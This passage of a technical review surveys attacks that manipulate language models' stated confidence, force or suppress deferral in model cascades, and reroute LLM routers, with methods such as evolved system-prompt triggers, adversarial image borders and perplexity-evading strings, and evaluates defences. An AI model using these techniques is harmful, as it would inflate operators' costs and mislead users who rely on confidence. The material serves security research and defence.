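Many answers changed as well. The synonym search changed 23.5% of the answers that were originally right and 29.7% of those that were wrong. For random word edits, the shares were 43.1% and 65.8%. (These averages include a fifth way of asking, which counts only the samples that gave the most common answer. With it, the average falls in confidence are 5.3 and 6.9 points.)

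Obadinma and Zhu also report that attacks changed up to 100% of the right answers, but some of the extreme rates are based on very few questions. When Llama-3-8B reasoned first on TruthfulQA, the four searches changed 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 100% of its right answers. These are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the model answered only seven of the 200 questions correctly. Guessing among four options would give about 50 right answers, so the software may have failed to read many of the model's replies.

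The attacks also lowered the stated confidence of larger models. Random word edits lowered it by 4.7 points in Llama-3-70B, about half as much as in the 8B model, and by 6.6 points in GPT-4o, slightly more than in GPT-3.5. The mixed search lowered it by 4.2 points in Llama-3-70B and 4.8 points in GPT-4o. The two GPT-4o figures are swapped between the paper's summary and its detailed results.

### Attacks on the instructions and the worked example

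Attacks on the system prompt were more effective than attacks on the question. The table compares average drops, in points, across both main models, using only the plain request and the version that reasons first.

| Attacked text | Synonyms | Random word edits |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| System prompt | 5.9 | 11.2 |
| Worked example | 4.5 | 9.0 |

Edits to the worked example changed the most answers. Random word edits there changed 54.6% of the correct answers, compared with 46.0% for the same kind of edits to the system prompt. Some of the effect in both places may come from garbled instructions, since both texts tell the model what to write and in which format.

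Changing the form of the confidence statement gave little protection. When the models chose from seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "very uncertain", average confidence on TruthfulQA still fell by about six points for both Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. Asking for confidence in a separate request, after the answer, didn't help consistently either, with average falls of 8.6 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.8 for GPT-3.5.

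### Evolved triggers and the "30%" figure

The searches described so far start over for every input. Obadinma and Zhu also looked for a single piece of text that lowers confidence on many questions when added to the system prompt. Their genetic algorithm starts with 20 strings of random words and scores each by the average confidence the model states on a sample of training questions. It keeps the strings that produce the lowest confidence, splices pairs of them together, replaces some words at random and repeats the process for 20 to 50 generations. By the formula in the paper, this takes roughly 36,000 to 65,000 calls to the model, but the attacker can then reuse the result. A second version uses GPT-4 to combine and rephrase whole sentences, which look less suspicious than a string of unrelated words.

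They tested the finished triggers on questions not used in the search and compared them with random words related to confidence.

| Text added to the system prompt | Average fall, Llama-3-8B (points) | Average fall, GPT-3.5 (points) | Right answers changed, Llama-3-8B | Right answers changed, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 | 0.8 | 45.2% | 5.9% |
| Evolved words | 10.3 | 1.6 | 55.9% | 6.9% |
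| Evolved sentences | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.2% | 6.5% |

The evolved words lowered stated confidence on Llama-3-8B but hardly did so on GPT-3.5, where the evolved sentences worked better. On Llama-3-8B, random words changed nearly as many correct answers as the evolved words did, so the search for low confidence explains few of those changes. The sentences evolved on TruthfulQA with GPT-3.5 also lowered confidence on the other two datasets, by an average of 9.3 and 5.6 points.

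According to the paper's introduction, attacks reduce average confidence by up to 30%. This matches the largest result for a trigger, a fall of 29.5 points when Llama-3-8B reasoned first on TruthfulQA. There are 48 such averages, one for each combination of trigger type, model, question set and way of asking, and most are far lower. On StrategyQA, the evolved words lowered the same model's confidence by 24.7 points when it reasoned first and by 0.2 points when the team averaged several samples. Some edits to the system prompt had larger effects than any trigger. Random word edits there lowered Llama's confidence on StrategyQA from 92.4% to 51.8%. The averages of six to eight points are a better guide to the usual effect of an attack on a question.

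### How much of the fall comes from selection

A search that keeps only the edits that lower confidence will find a fall even if edits have no systematic effect. Suppose a harmless edit has a 5% chance of lowering stated confidence from 90% to 80%, a 5% chance of raising it to 100% and no effect otherwise. The average effect of an edit is zero. But the chance that at least one of ten edits lowers confidence is

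$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

An attacker who tries ten edits and keeps one that lowers the model's stated confidence will therefore affect 40% of the questions and report an average fall of 4 points. In the experiments, successful searches took about ten tries on average, and random word edits affected 42.5% of the questions. Random variation in the stated confidence could account for much of the result.

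The attack can still do harm despite this objection. For three of the four ways of asking, the team set the sampling temperature to zero, so the same edited question should give the same low number again, and an attacker who finds such an edit can reuse it. But selection undermines the idea that small edits generally lower confidence, and therefore any conclusion about users who make such edits by accident.

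Some of the fall in confidence measured by averaging three random samples may disappear on a second run. Averaging should make confidence steadier, yet random word edits lowered it by 11.5 points on Llama-3-8B, compared with 6.0 for a single reasoned reply. A search that selected edits whose samples happened to give low confidence would produce this pattern. The average also includes samples that gave other answers, which may explain part of the difference. Asking each edited question again with fresh samples would be a simple check.

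The triggers are better evidence, because Obadinma and Zhu tested them on new questions and compared them with random words. On Llama-3-8B, the triggers lowered confidence by 10.3 points, compared with 0.3 for random words. Selection does not explain that difference, although choosing the largest of 48 averages as the headline result reintroduces selection bias.

For edits to questions, the closest thing to a control is a test on film reviews that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge their sentiment, without selecting the edits for their effect on confidence. These attacks on answers also lowered confidence a little. GPT-3.5's stated confidence fell by 3.7 points on average across the four ways of asking for it, much less than its accuracy, which fell from 100% to about 86%. For Llama-3-8B, the change in confidence ranged from a fall of 5.0 points to a rise of 1.1.

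### Changed answers and unreadable replies

Lower confidence can be appropriate when an edit turns a right answer into a wrong one. The similarity limit doesn't prevent such edits, because deleting one word from a short question can change its meaning while leaving the embedding close to the original. The team therefore ran random word edits again and rejected any that changed the answer. Average confidence still fell by 9.2 points in Llama-3-8B and 5.0 in GPT-3.5, compared with 10.2 and 5.1 when such edits were allowed. So the attack doesn't depend on changing the answer, although the largest falls in the original search were on questions where the answer did change.

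The scoring of unreadable replies may exaggerate some results. If a model refused to answer or gave no number, the team recorded a confidence of one divided by the number of options, or 25% for a four-option question. A change from 90% to no number would count as a fall of 65 points. The search rejected edits that removed the number unless the answer changed too, and the team describes unreadable replies as rare. But if even 5% of replies were unreadable and each counted as a 65-point fall, they would add more than three points to the average fall.

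Another experiment suggests that stated confidence is generally unresponsive to changes in the input. The team removed the words of each question one at a time, starting with the most influential. Average confidence changed by less than 15% even when most of the question was gone, although the answers changed increasingly often.

### Calibration and attacks that raise confidence

Lowering the confidence of an overconfident model can make it better calibrated. ECE rose in 16 of 24 comparisons for GPT-4o but in only 10 of 24 for Llama-3-70B, which was more overconfident to begin with. In one comparison, Llama-3-70B's ECE fell from 0.300 to 0.187 under attack. The lowered confidence can still mislead, because the size of the drop depends on which edits the attacker's search happened to find and need not be related to whether the answer is right.

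All the searches try to lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu argue that raising it is possible but offers less to gain, because the models are already so confident. A model that averages 94% can rise by only six points. But an attacker would want to raise confidence in particular wrong answers that would otherwise look doubtful, and the average doesn't show how much room there is to do that.

Their tests of open instructions show that stated confidence can rise if it isn't already near the maximum. An instruction to be fully certain raised GPT-3.5's confidence by 28 points, from about 69% to 97%, when the model gave a number for every step. Opposite instructions lowered both models' confidence by more than 60 points under the plain request, far more than any hidden edit did. An attacker who can add an obvious instruction unnoticed therefore doesn't need to search for a hidden edit.

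All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to current models. Obadinma and Zhu also tried several standard defences, with mostly poor results (see the section on defences without retraining).

### Stated confidence as a guide to changing the answer

Stated confidence can also help an attacker who wants the model to give a wrong answer. Suppose a model sorts reviews into positive and negative and returns only the label. If the attacker replaces a word and the label stays the same, the attacker can't tell whether the edit brought the label closer to changing. If the model also states its confidence, a fall from 90% to 80% suggests that the edit is worth keeping.

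In an idealised case, three words have ten possible replacements each, and only one combination changes the label. An attacker who sees only labels may have to try all 1,000 combinations. If the attacker also sees the model's confidence, and each correct replacement lowers it by itself, the attacker can find the replacement for each word separately, in at most 30 tries.

In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) built an attack guided by the model's stated confidence. The attack asks the model for a label and a confidence value, edits the text within set limits, asks again, and compares the two confidence values to decide whether to keep the edit. In tests on three data sets with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, it outperformed earlier word-substitution attacks that had access only to the label.

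Chen, Tang and Chen (2025), in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs*, found that different prompt templates gave clearly different confidence values although the label stayed the same. Their attack combines these values to estimate which words matter most, then replaces those words. On the same two models and three classification tasks, it raised the success rate and improved query efficiency. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* extends the idea to other attacks on systems that return only text.

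Formento and colleagues report that the confidence they obtained was well calibrated, whereas Obadinma and Zhu found verbal confidence badly calibrated and only weakly related to token probability. The attacks can work in either case, because they only require that edits which bring the answer closer to changing tend to lower the stated confidence. A stated 80% doesn't have to mean an 80% chance of being right. Temperature scaling would preserve this tendency.

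### Showing confidence to users

Lowering a model's confidence can harm users. Obadinma and Zhu give the example of a lawyer who uses a model to decide which earlier cases are relevant and reads only those above a confidence threshold. Someone who tampers with the database could push relevant cases below the threshold, and the lawyer would never see them. People may also stop relying on a model that seems unsure of right answers. Obadinma and Zhu cite an experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues in which a few correct answers given with low confidence reduced users' trust and worsened their performance for a long time afterwards.

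Showing confidence helps honest users, but it also gives attackers feedback on every attempt. Hiding the number does little in an open chat, because anyone can ask the model for it. Hiding it can help in a service with a fixed prompt, such as a filter for online posts, where the person submitting the text needs only the decision. The service could show the number only to the moderators who review the posts. They would still have to treat it with caution, because a post's author can influence the number without seeing it.

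## Exploiting systems that defer when confidence is low

In a cascade, the operator pays for a stronger model only when the cheap model's confidence is low. An attacker who can change that confidence can change how much the operator spends and how many mistakes reach users, even if the cheap model's answers stay the same.

### The deferral rule and its costs

Let y<sub>cheap</sub>(x) be the cheap model's answer to question x, c(x) its confidence in that answer, and τ a threshold. The cascade returns

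$$y(x) = \begin{cases} y_{\text{cheap}}(x) & \text{if } c(x) \ge \tau \\ y_{\text{strong}}(x) & \text{if } c(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

Operators usually set τ on ordinary questions, so that a chosen share with the lowest confidence goes to the strong model.

A router chooses a model before either one has answered. It is usually a small classifier that estimates the question's difficulty and sends it to one of the models. A router therefore runs only one model per question, while a cascade runs the cheap model on every question.

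Suppose an answer costs 1 unit from the cheap model and 20 from the strong model. If a share r of questions goes to the strong model, a cascade costs 1 + 20r per question, and a router costs 1 + 19r plus a little for the classifier.

| Share sent to the strong model | Cascade | Router |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 19 | 18.1 |
| 100% | 21 | 20 |

Using the strong model alone would cost 20, so a cascade that defers more than 95% of its questions costs more.

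Needless deferral wastes the operator's money by sending the strong model questions that the cheap model could have handled. Suppressed deferral leaves the cheap model's wrong answers uncorrected. Suppose the cheap model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the strong model would correct 15 of the other 20. A cascade that defers exactly those 20 gets 95 right at a cost of 5 per question. If an attacker raises the cheap model's confidence until nothing is deferred, the cascade gets 80 right at a cost of 1 per question, which would look like an improvement to an operator who monitored only spending.

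### How good deferral signals are without an attacker

Deferring a question improves the result only if the cheap model is wrong and the strong model is right. Confidence in the cheap model's answer is direct evidence about whether that answer is wrong, but not about whether the strong model will be right.

In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested how well a small model's uncertainty predicts its own errors and whether a larger model would correct them. For each of 250 school mathematics problems, they sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 1B, grouped the answers by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. The entropy separated the model's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.871. The AUROC fell to 0.734 for predicting whether the larger Gemma 3 12B would correct a wrong answer. Both models failed on 42.8% of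 the problems, and the small model's uncertainty can't show which of its errors the larger model would repeat.

Part of any such signal may reflect how hard a question looks. On the school problems, the number of calculation steps in the reference solution predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of only 0.649, so entropy added information. On a set of artificial sums, however, entropy scored 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, while a rule based on the number of digits and operations, which doesn't require running a model, scored 0.839 and 0.830.

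With the entropy signal, the best cascade deferred 56% of the school problems to the large model and got 52.8% of all the problems right. The small model alone got 37.2% right, and the large model alone got 48.4%. The cascade beat the large model because it kept some of the small model's right answers to problems that the large model would have gotten wrong.

It was also too expensive. If a strong answer costs R times as much as a cheap one and the signal needs k samples, the cascade is cheaper than the strong model alone only when

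$$k + rR < R, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r < 1 - \frac{k}{R}$$

Pishehvar and colleagues estimated R at 12 from the models' sizes. With ten samples, the cascade used 16.7 units of compute per question, 39% more than always using the large model. Five samples gave almost the same AUROC and reduced compute to 11.6 units, with 52.0% accuracy. Sampling also makes needless deferral more damaging. In the example where the strong model uses 20 units, taking ten samples would lower the break-even point from 95% deferral to 50%.

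Readouts that need no extra samples take less compute but are usually weaker. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested nine deferral scores on five benchmarks with a pool of eight models. Seven of the scores estimate whether the current model is right, and their AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.80 in the cascades that performed best on calibration data. Even so, cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models did not improve results in 118 of 135 comparisons.

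Bouchard also derived how much a score gains over deferring the same number of questions at random, averaged over all deferral rates. For two models,

$$\text{gain} = a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are the accuracies of the cheap and the strong model. A<sub>1</sub> is the AUROC of the cheap model's confidence for its own answers, and A<sub>2</sub> is the AUROC of the same confidence for the strong model's answers. Suppose the cheap model is right 60% of the time, the strong one 80%, and A<sub>1</sub> is 0.9. If A<sub>2</sub> is 0.6, the gain is 8.0 points. If A<sub>2</sub> is also 0.9, the confidence mostly reflects difficulty that both models share, and the gain is 3.2 points. A high AUROC for the cheap model's own errors therefore doesn't guarantee useful deferral.

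An attack on the ranking can push A<sub>1</sub> below 0.5, as the attack by Khanmohammadi and colleagues did for most readouts. The first term of the formula then becomes negative, and the operator would do better to defer at random unless A<sub>2</sub> falls too.

### The Forced Deferral Attack

A user who pays a fixed price for a service based on a cascade has a reason to cause needless deferral, since it gets them better answers while the operator bears the extra cost. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for such a user. The attack alters images, so it applies to cascades of models that answer questions about pictures.

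The attacker shrinks the picture slightly and surrounds it with a patterned border 16 pixels wide, leaving the question unchanged. At the resolution used in the experiments, the border covers about 14% of the image. A person would notice it, but an automated service may have nobody checking the images. The attacker calculates the pattern once, using the cheap model's raw scores, and can then add it to any picture.

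The attacker doesn't know which readout the operator uses or where the threshold lies, so the attack targets the probabilities on which many readouts depend. The cheap model first answers a question about the original picture, writing L tokens. At each step t, the attacker flattens the model's distribution by dividing its raw scores by a temperature of 3 or 4, which gives a target distribution q<sub>t</sub>. The search then looks for the border δ that minimises

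$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\left(q_t \,\|\, p_t^{\delta}\right)$$

averaged over many training pictures. Here p<sub>t</sub><sup>δ</sup> is the cheap model's distribution when it sees the picture with the border and the same preceding tokens. The flattened target keeps the tokens in their original order, so it stays tied to the original answer. A flatter distribution lowers token probabilities, and it also makes sampled answers vary more, which lowers sampling agreement.

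The next table shows average confidence on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about pictures, before and after the attack. Liu and colleagues did not test verbal confidence.

| Readout | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.87 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.09 |
| Geometric mean over the whole reply | 0.86 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.59 |
| Word overlap between sampled replies | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.24 |

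The fall to 0.04 is larger than uncertainty between the options can explain. If all the probability stayed on four answer letters, the most likely one would have at least 0.25. Most of the probability must have moved to tokens that aren't answer letters. A confidence measure that compared only the letters might therefore fall less.

On all three benchmarks, nearly every attacked question went to the strong model, even at most thresholds that deferred a small share of ordinary questions. Blurring the picture had little effect, and adding an instruction to look for a counterargument had a moderate effect. The cascade in the worked example would cost 3 per question at a threshold that normally defers 10% of questions, and 21 if it deferred all of them.

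The users did get better answers. The table shows the accuracy of the whole cascade at the 10% threshold, with answer probability as the confidence measure.

| Benchmark | Gemma 4 (E2B, then 26B) | Qwen3-VL (2B, then 32B) |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 74.4% → 89.7% | 80.2% → 88.9% |
| MMMU | 40.2% → 55.1% | 42.0% → 59.7% |
| ScienceQA | 74.8% → 87.3% | 88.4% → 94.9% |

The MMBench results are less precise because they cover only 117 pictures. When a cheap model from one family was paired with a strong model from the other, accuracy also rose under attack in five of six cases. The exception was Qwen followed by Gemma on ScienceQA, where accuracy fell from 88.4% without an attack to 87.6% with one.

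The attack's effect depended on its target. When the team instead pushed the weaker Gemma model towards equal probabilities for all tokens, the cascade got about 73% right on MMBench, slightly less than with no attack. This would happen if the border made the picture less useful to the strong model or caused fewer deferrals.

Three common ways of cleaning up an image failed to stop the attack on the Qwen cascade. Reducing the number of colours had little effect, and adding random noise weakened the attack only at thresholds that defer few ordinary questions. JPEG compression helped most but did not restore normal deferral. Cropping the outer pixels would remove this border, but it would also cut the edges off ordinary pictures. An attacker could respond by spreading the pattern over the whole image, which was nearly as effective in the Gemma cascade, with 86.3% accuracy on MMBench.

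A border trained on MMBench also worked on the other two benchmarks. In all these tests, however, the attacker had used scores from the cascade's own cheap model. The evidence for the attack is therefore strongest for cascades whose cheap model is openly available.

### Attacking the cheap model and the decision module together

Many text cascades decide whether to defer using a separate decision module, a small classifier that reads the question and the cheap model's answer and estimates whether the answer is good enough. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked both the cheap model and the decision module by adding a short string to the end of the question.

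The attack builds the string by alternating two steps. One adds tokens that make the cheap model answer wrongly. The other adds tokens that steer the decision module, with a preference for those that don't undo the wrong answer. The attacker also sets p, the share of wrong answers that the module should pass to the strong model. At p = 0 the attack tries to get every wrong answer accepted, which suppresses deferral, and at p = 1 it tries to send every question to the strong model.

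This attack changes answers, and its search uses the right answer to each question, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. So it is a better model of sabotage than of a customer trying to get more for their money.

The study covers 33 cascade configurations, 23 with two models and ten with three. The table shows the largest losses alongside the medians across eleven combinations of cascade and task with detailed results. All changes are relative to the cascade without an attack.

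| Measure | Largest change | Where it occurred | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, p = 0 | −84.6% | Reading comprehension, three models | −72% |
| Token cost, p = 1 | +148.9% | Reading comprehension, two models | +55% |
| Running time, p = 1 | +108.9% | Writing sentences from given words, two models | +40% |

The largest fall in accuracy was from 81.0% to 12.5%. The largest loss of accuracy and the largest increase in cost come from different settings of the attack, so an operator would not suffer both at once. In a cascade that sorted financial headlines, with GPT-2 as the cheap model, setting the attack's p to 0 lowered accuracy from 78% to 23% but also cut the cost by 46%. At p = 1, accuracy was 63% and the cost rose by 67%. At p = 0.6, accuracy was 50% and the cost rose by 37%.

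Adding meaningless text of any kind caused some of the harm. A random string lowered accuracy on the headlines to 69.5% and raised the cost by 25%.

Sun and colleagues also compared the error rate of a cascade with that of its strong model alone. With two models, the difference is

$$e_{\text{cascade}} - e_{\text{strong}} = P(\text{accept})\left[e_{\text{cheap} \mid \text{accept}} - e_{\text{strong} \mid \text{accept}}\right]$$

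where the bracket contains the two models' error rates on the questions for which the cascade accepts the cheap answer. An attacker can increase the difference by having more cheap answers accepted or by making the accepted ones worse. The team concluded that cascades are inherently less accurate than their strong model, on the condition that the strong model does at least as well on the accepted questions and better on some of them. That condition doesn't always hold. Their own headline cascade was right 78% of the time before the attack, compared with 76% for its strong model, and the best cascade in the mathematics experiment also beat its large model.

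The attack was weaker on commercial models. Strings made for open cascades, used unchanged on two-model cascades such as Grok 3 mini followed by Claude Opus 4.5, lowered accuracy by 15.5 to 19.5 points. They also lowered costs by 15% to 45%, although the paper describes costs as rising. These tests used strings made with p = 0, so they are evidence that suppressed deferral can transfer, but not that an attacker can raise costs this way. Part of the accuracy loss came from the strong models, which made more mistakes when the string was present. Opus 4.5's accuracy on its own fell from 94% to 88%.

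Filters that trim suspicious text recovered some of the accuracy. On the headlines at p = 0, they raised it from 23% to between 41.5% and 50%, still well below the original 78%. Stricter settings caught more attacks but also interfered with ordinary questions. The filter that stopped the most attacks (79%) detects text with unusually few characters per token, but at that setting it wrongly acted on 46% of clean questions.

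### Attacks on routers

A router has no answer to assess, so an attacker has to make the question itself look difficult. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, did this by placing a short string of tokens before the question. Their search changes one token at a time and keeps the replacement that most raises the router's difficulty score. The attacker can reuse the string with any question. Adding an instruction to treat the question as complex did not work well.

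An attacker may want to raise the operator's costs or to get the strong model at a discount. If an application charges 6 per question because its router sends most questions to the cheap model, a user who reaches the strong model every time pays 6 for an answer that costs the operator 20.

The team tested four open routers, set to send about half of all questions to the strong model. When the attacker knew the router, 73% to 100% of the questions that would have gone to the cheap model went to the strong one, and none moved from the strong model to the cheap one. The added string did little harm to the answers. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, because the strong model was much better at it. Strings made for one router also worked on others, but the success rate varied from 16% to 100%.

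Results on commercial routers in late 2024 were just as uneven. On Unify, the strings moved 79% to 91% of the cheap model's questions to the strong model and raised the total cost by a factor of 1.7. On OpenRouter, nine of 40 strings sent every question to GPT-4o, which made the set of questions more than eight times as expensive to answer. NotDiamond was more robust, and the strings moved only 15% to 21% of the cheap model's questions. It already sent 82% of ordinary questions to the strong model, so an attacker also had less to gain.

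The strings look like gibberish, so one possible defense is to filter questions by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For one router, a perplexity threshold caught 97% of the altered questions and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. But when the search also kept the string's perplexity close to that of normal questions, the same threshold caught none of the altered questions, and the attack remained about as successful.

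Shafran and colleagues also suggest looking for users whose questions reach the strong model unusually often. This could work against forced deferral in cascades too, because it doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. If each of a user's questions has a 20% chance of deferral, ten deferrals in a row would happen by chance about once in ten million. But some users ask mostly hard questions, so a long run of deferrals is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack.

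## Defences that work without retraining the model

Many developers can't retrain the model they use, because they access it through a commercial service or lack the money. They can still clean the input before it reaches the model, test whether the answer stays the same when they deliberately alter the input, or check the answer using something outside the model.

### Ordinary tests and adaptive tests

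A defence can improve calibration on ordinary questions and still fail against an attacker, because an attacker who knows the defence can look for inputs that get past it. An adaptive test includes such an attacker. Many studies instead use an attack designed without the defence in mind, which is an easier test to pass.

A defence needs testing against an attack aimed at its own mechanism. The perplexity filter against attacks on routers, for example, caught nearly all the altered questions until the attack was adapted to evade it, and then caught none. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite several earlier studies of image classifiers that reached the same conclusion.

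| Defence | Ordinary inputs | Attack not aimed at the defence | Attack aimed at the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions | Shifts confidence | Makes the attack worse | No test |
| Add random typos and average | Shifts confidence | Little or no protection | No test |
| Filter out unlikely text | No false alarms, by design | Stops random words, misses most sentences | No test on stated confidence |
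| Add false hints and watch for changes | Better calibration | No test | No test |
| Compare confidence in rival answers | Better calibration | No test | No test |
| Average over noisy copies of a picture | No result | Appears to hold | Fails |
| Ask a second model | Moderate ranking | Keeps about half its advantage over chance | Fails |

Spelling correction, temperature scaling and sampling across paraphrases also helped on ordinary or accidentally damaged text, but those results don't show whether they work against attacks. The image clean-up methods that failed to stop forced deferral were tested against an attack that was not designed to get around them.

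### Cleaning the input

Obadinma and Zhu tried five defences against the triggers they had evolved to lower stated confidence. Most of the tests used the evolved sentences rather than the evolved strings of random words. Two of the defences alter the system prompt, where the trigger sits:

- **Rewording**: GPT-3.5 paraphrases the whole system prompt, including any trigger.
- **SmoothLLM**: the defender makes five copies of the system prompt, replaces 10% of the characters in each at random, runs all five, and takes the most common answer and the average confidence.

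A good defence would return confidence to its level on the original prompt, without changing confidence on prompts that contain no trigger. The next table gives the average distance from the original level in percentage points, calculated from the published results for three question sets and three ways of asking.

| Treatment | Llama-3-8B, no trigger | Llama-3-8B, trigger | GPT-3.5, no trigger | GPT-3.5, trigger |
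|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.9 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Rewording | 6.1 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| SmoothLLM | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.5 |

Rewording made the attack more harmful on both models. On medical questions with a plain request for confidence, the trigger alone lowered Llama's average confidence by 0.9 points, while the trigger followed by rewording lowered it by 34.5 points. SmoothLLM left the attack about as harmful as before. On Llama, both defences changed confidence more on harmless prompts than the trigger did on attacked ones.

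One likely reason is that the system prompt also contains the instructions for stating confidence, and the stated number is sensitive to their wording. A paraphrase may make the required format less clear. If the scoring again counted replies without a readable number as low-confidence, some of the largest falls may come from those replies. The evolved sentences are also requests for caution in ordinary English, so a faithful paraphrase preserves them.

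SmoothLLM was a defence against triggers that make a model break its rules. There, a majority vote can discard the copies on which the trigger still works, whereas an average includes every copy. If three of five copies still give a confidence of 60% instead of 90%, the average is 72%.

The other three defences try to detect the trigger and block the prompt. The perplexity filter blocks a prompt if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. For a prompt of N tokens,

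$$\ln(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability a language model gives to token i after the preceding ones. LLM-Guard, a toolkit for scanning prompts, includes a detector of gibberish. For GPT-3.5, the team also asked GPT-4 whether each prompt contained gibberish or an attempt to lower confidence. The table gives the range over the nine combinations of question set and way of asking, with the average in brackets. The catch rates for the perplexity filter and GPT-4 count only questions on which the trigger had lowered confidence, and those for LLM-Guard use the same measure.

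| Filter | Trigger | Triggers caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Random words | 86–100% (96%) | 0%, by design |
| Perplexity | Sentences | 0–75% (26%) | 0%, by design |
| LLM-Guard | Sentences | 0–100% (22%) | 0–12% (2%) |
| GPT-4 | Sentences | 0–24% (7%) | 0–19% (5%) |

The team chose a threshold at which the perplexity filter blocked no harmless prompts, so that result is weak evidence of how many it would block among new prompts. GPT-4 was hardly better than chance, and in three of the nine combinations it blocked a larger share of harmless prompts than of attacked ones.

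The perplexity filter misses added natural sentences because they barely change the prompt's average −ln p per token. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with an average of 2. Adding 20 tokens of random words with an average of 10 raises the prompt's average to 2.8, while adding 20 tokens of plausible prose with an average of 3 raises it only to 2.1.

Obadinma and Zhu describe a trade-off in which more effective triggers are easier to detect. That holds for Llama-3-8B, where random words lowered confidence most. On GPT-3.5, sentences were more effective than random words, so a perplexity filter would stop the weaker random-word trigger and let most of the stronger sentence triggers through. All these tests put the trigger in the system prompt, so they don't show whether any of the five defences would help against synonyms or typos in the question.

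For images, the results depend more clearly on what the attacker knows. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that JPEG compression at a quality setting of 50 reduced the range over which their attack could move confidence by between a quarter and two thirds. They also tested randomised smoothing, which averages a result over copies of the input with random noise added. It appeared to withstand an attack designed without the defence in mind, but failed against one adapted to it. They ran these tests on only some of their models and benchmarks, so it is uncertain how widely the failure extends.

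### Disturbing the answer with false hints

A developer can also add misleading text, rather than remove it, and check whether the model's answer changes. *CaliDist* (June 2026) is based on the observation that models are more often wrong on questions where a false hint changes their answer. It uses this pattern to correct the model's original confidence and leaves the original answer unchanged.

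The method first asks the question normally, which gives an answer with confidence p. It then asks again with a hint in favour of each rejected option. The hints come in three styles:

- **Assertion**: the prompt attributes the wrong option to a source such as an expert or a textbook.
- **Probe**: the prompt asks whether the answer could be the wrong option.
- **Sample corruption**: the misleading claim goes into the material itself, for example at the end of a sentence the model has to judge.

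With k hints, let p′<sub>j</sub> be the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives after hint j. Two numbers summarise the changes:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,:\,\text{answer changed}} p'_j, \qquad \delta = \left|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p'_j\,\right|$$

The first, μ, is high when hints often change the answer and the model is confident in the new one. The second, δ, is the shift in average confidence. They combine into a reliability score λ, which sets the factor that multiplies the original confidence:

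$$\lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta + \epsilon}, \qquad p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p}{1 + e^{-\beta(\lambda - \alpha)}}$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Before the last step, the method rescales λ to between 0 and 10. It sets α and β for each task by minimising the Brier score on 200 questions with known answers.

Suppose a model picks Canberra over Sydney and Melbourne with 90% confidence. After a hint for Sydney it still says Canberra, at 80%. After a hint for Melbourne it switches to Melbourne, at 60%. Then μ is 0.30, δ is 0.20 and λ is 3.5. Leaving out the rescaling, and with α at 2 and β at 1, the factor is 0.82 and the corrected confidence is 74%. With the same settings, *CaliDist* works through three other cases that start at 90%:

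| Response to the hints | μ | Average confidence after hints | λ | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer with high confidence | 0.95 | 95% | 1.0 | 24% |
| Keeps its answer and its confidence | 0.05 | 90% | Very large | 90% |
| Mostly keeps its answer but loses confidence | 0.10 | 40% | 1.8 | 41% |

Dividing by δ can make an unstable answer score higher than a stable one. If every hint changes the answer and the new confidence is always exactly 90%, then μ is 0.9 and δ is zero, so λ is enormous. An answer that no hint changes, but whose average confidence moves by one percentage point, gets a λ of only 100. The problem is most likely with verbal confidence, since models tend to repeat a few round numbers.

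The tests covered seven tasks with fixed answer options, including sentence inference, topic classification and algebra problems. Each task had 1,000 test questions. The commercial models were tested on three of the tasks, and the tests of verbal confidence on open models covered five. The table gives average ECE in percentage points before and after correction with the assertion style.

| Model | Token probability | Verbal confidence |
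|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.2 → 4.4 | 18.0 → 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 → 3.8 | 14.8 → 7.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16.2 → 4.3 | 18.6 → 11.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 35.1 → 4.6 | 22.9 → 13.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 → 3.6 | 11.9 → 12.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 → 4.3 | 12.7 → 13.0 |

*CaliDist* reports that its method lowered average ECE from 23% to 7%. But even the best style lowered average ECE by less than one point for verbal confidence on the two commercial models.

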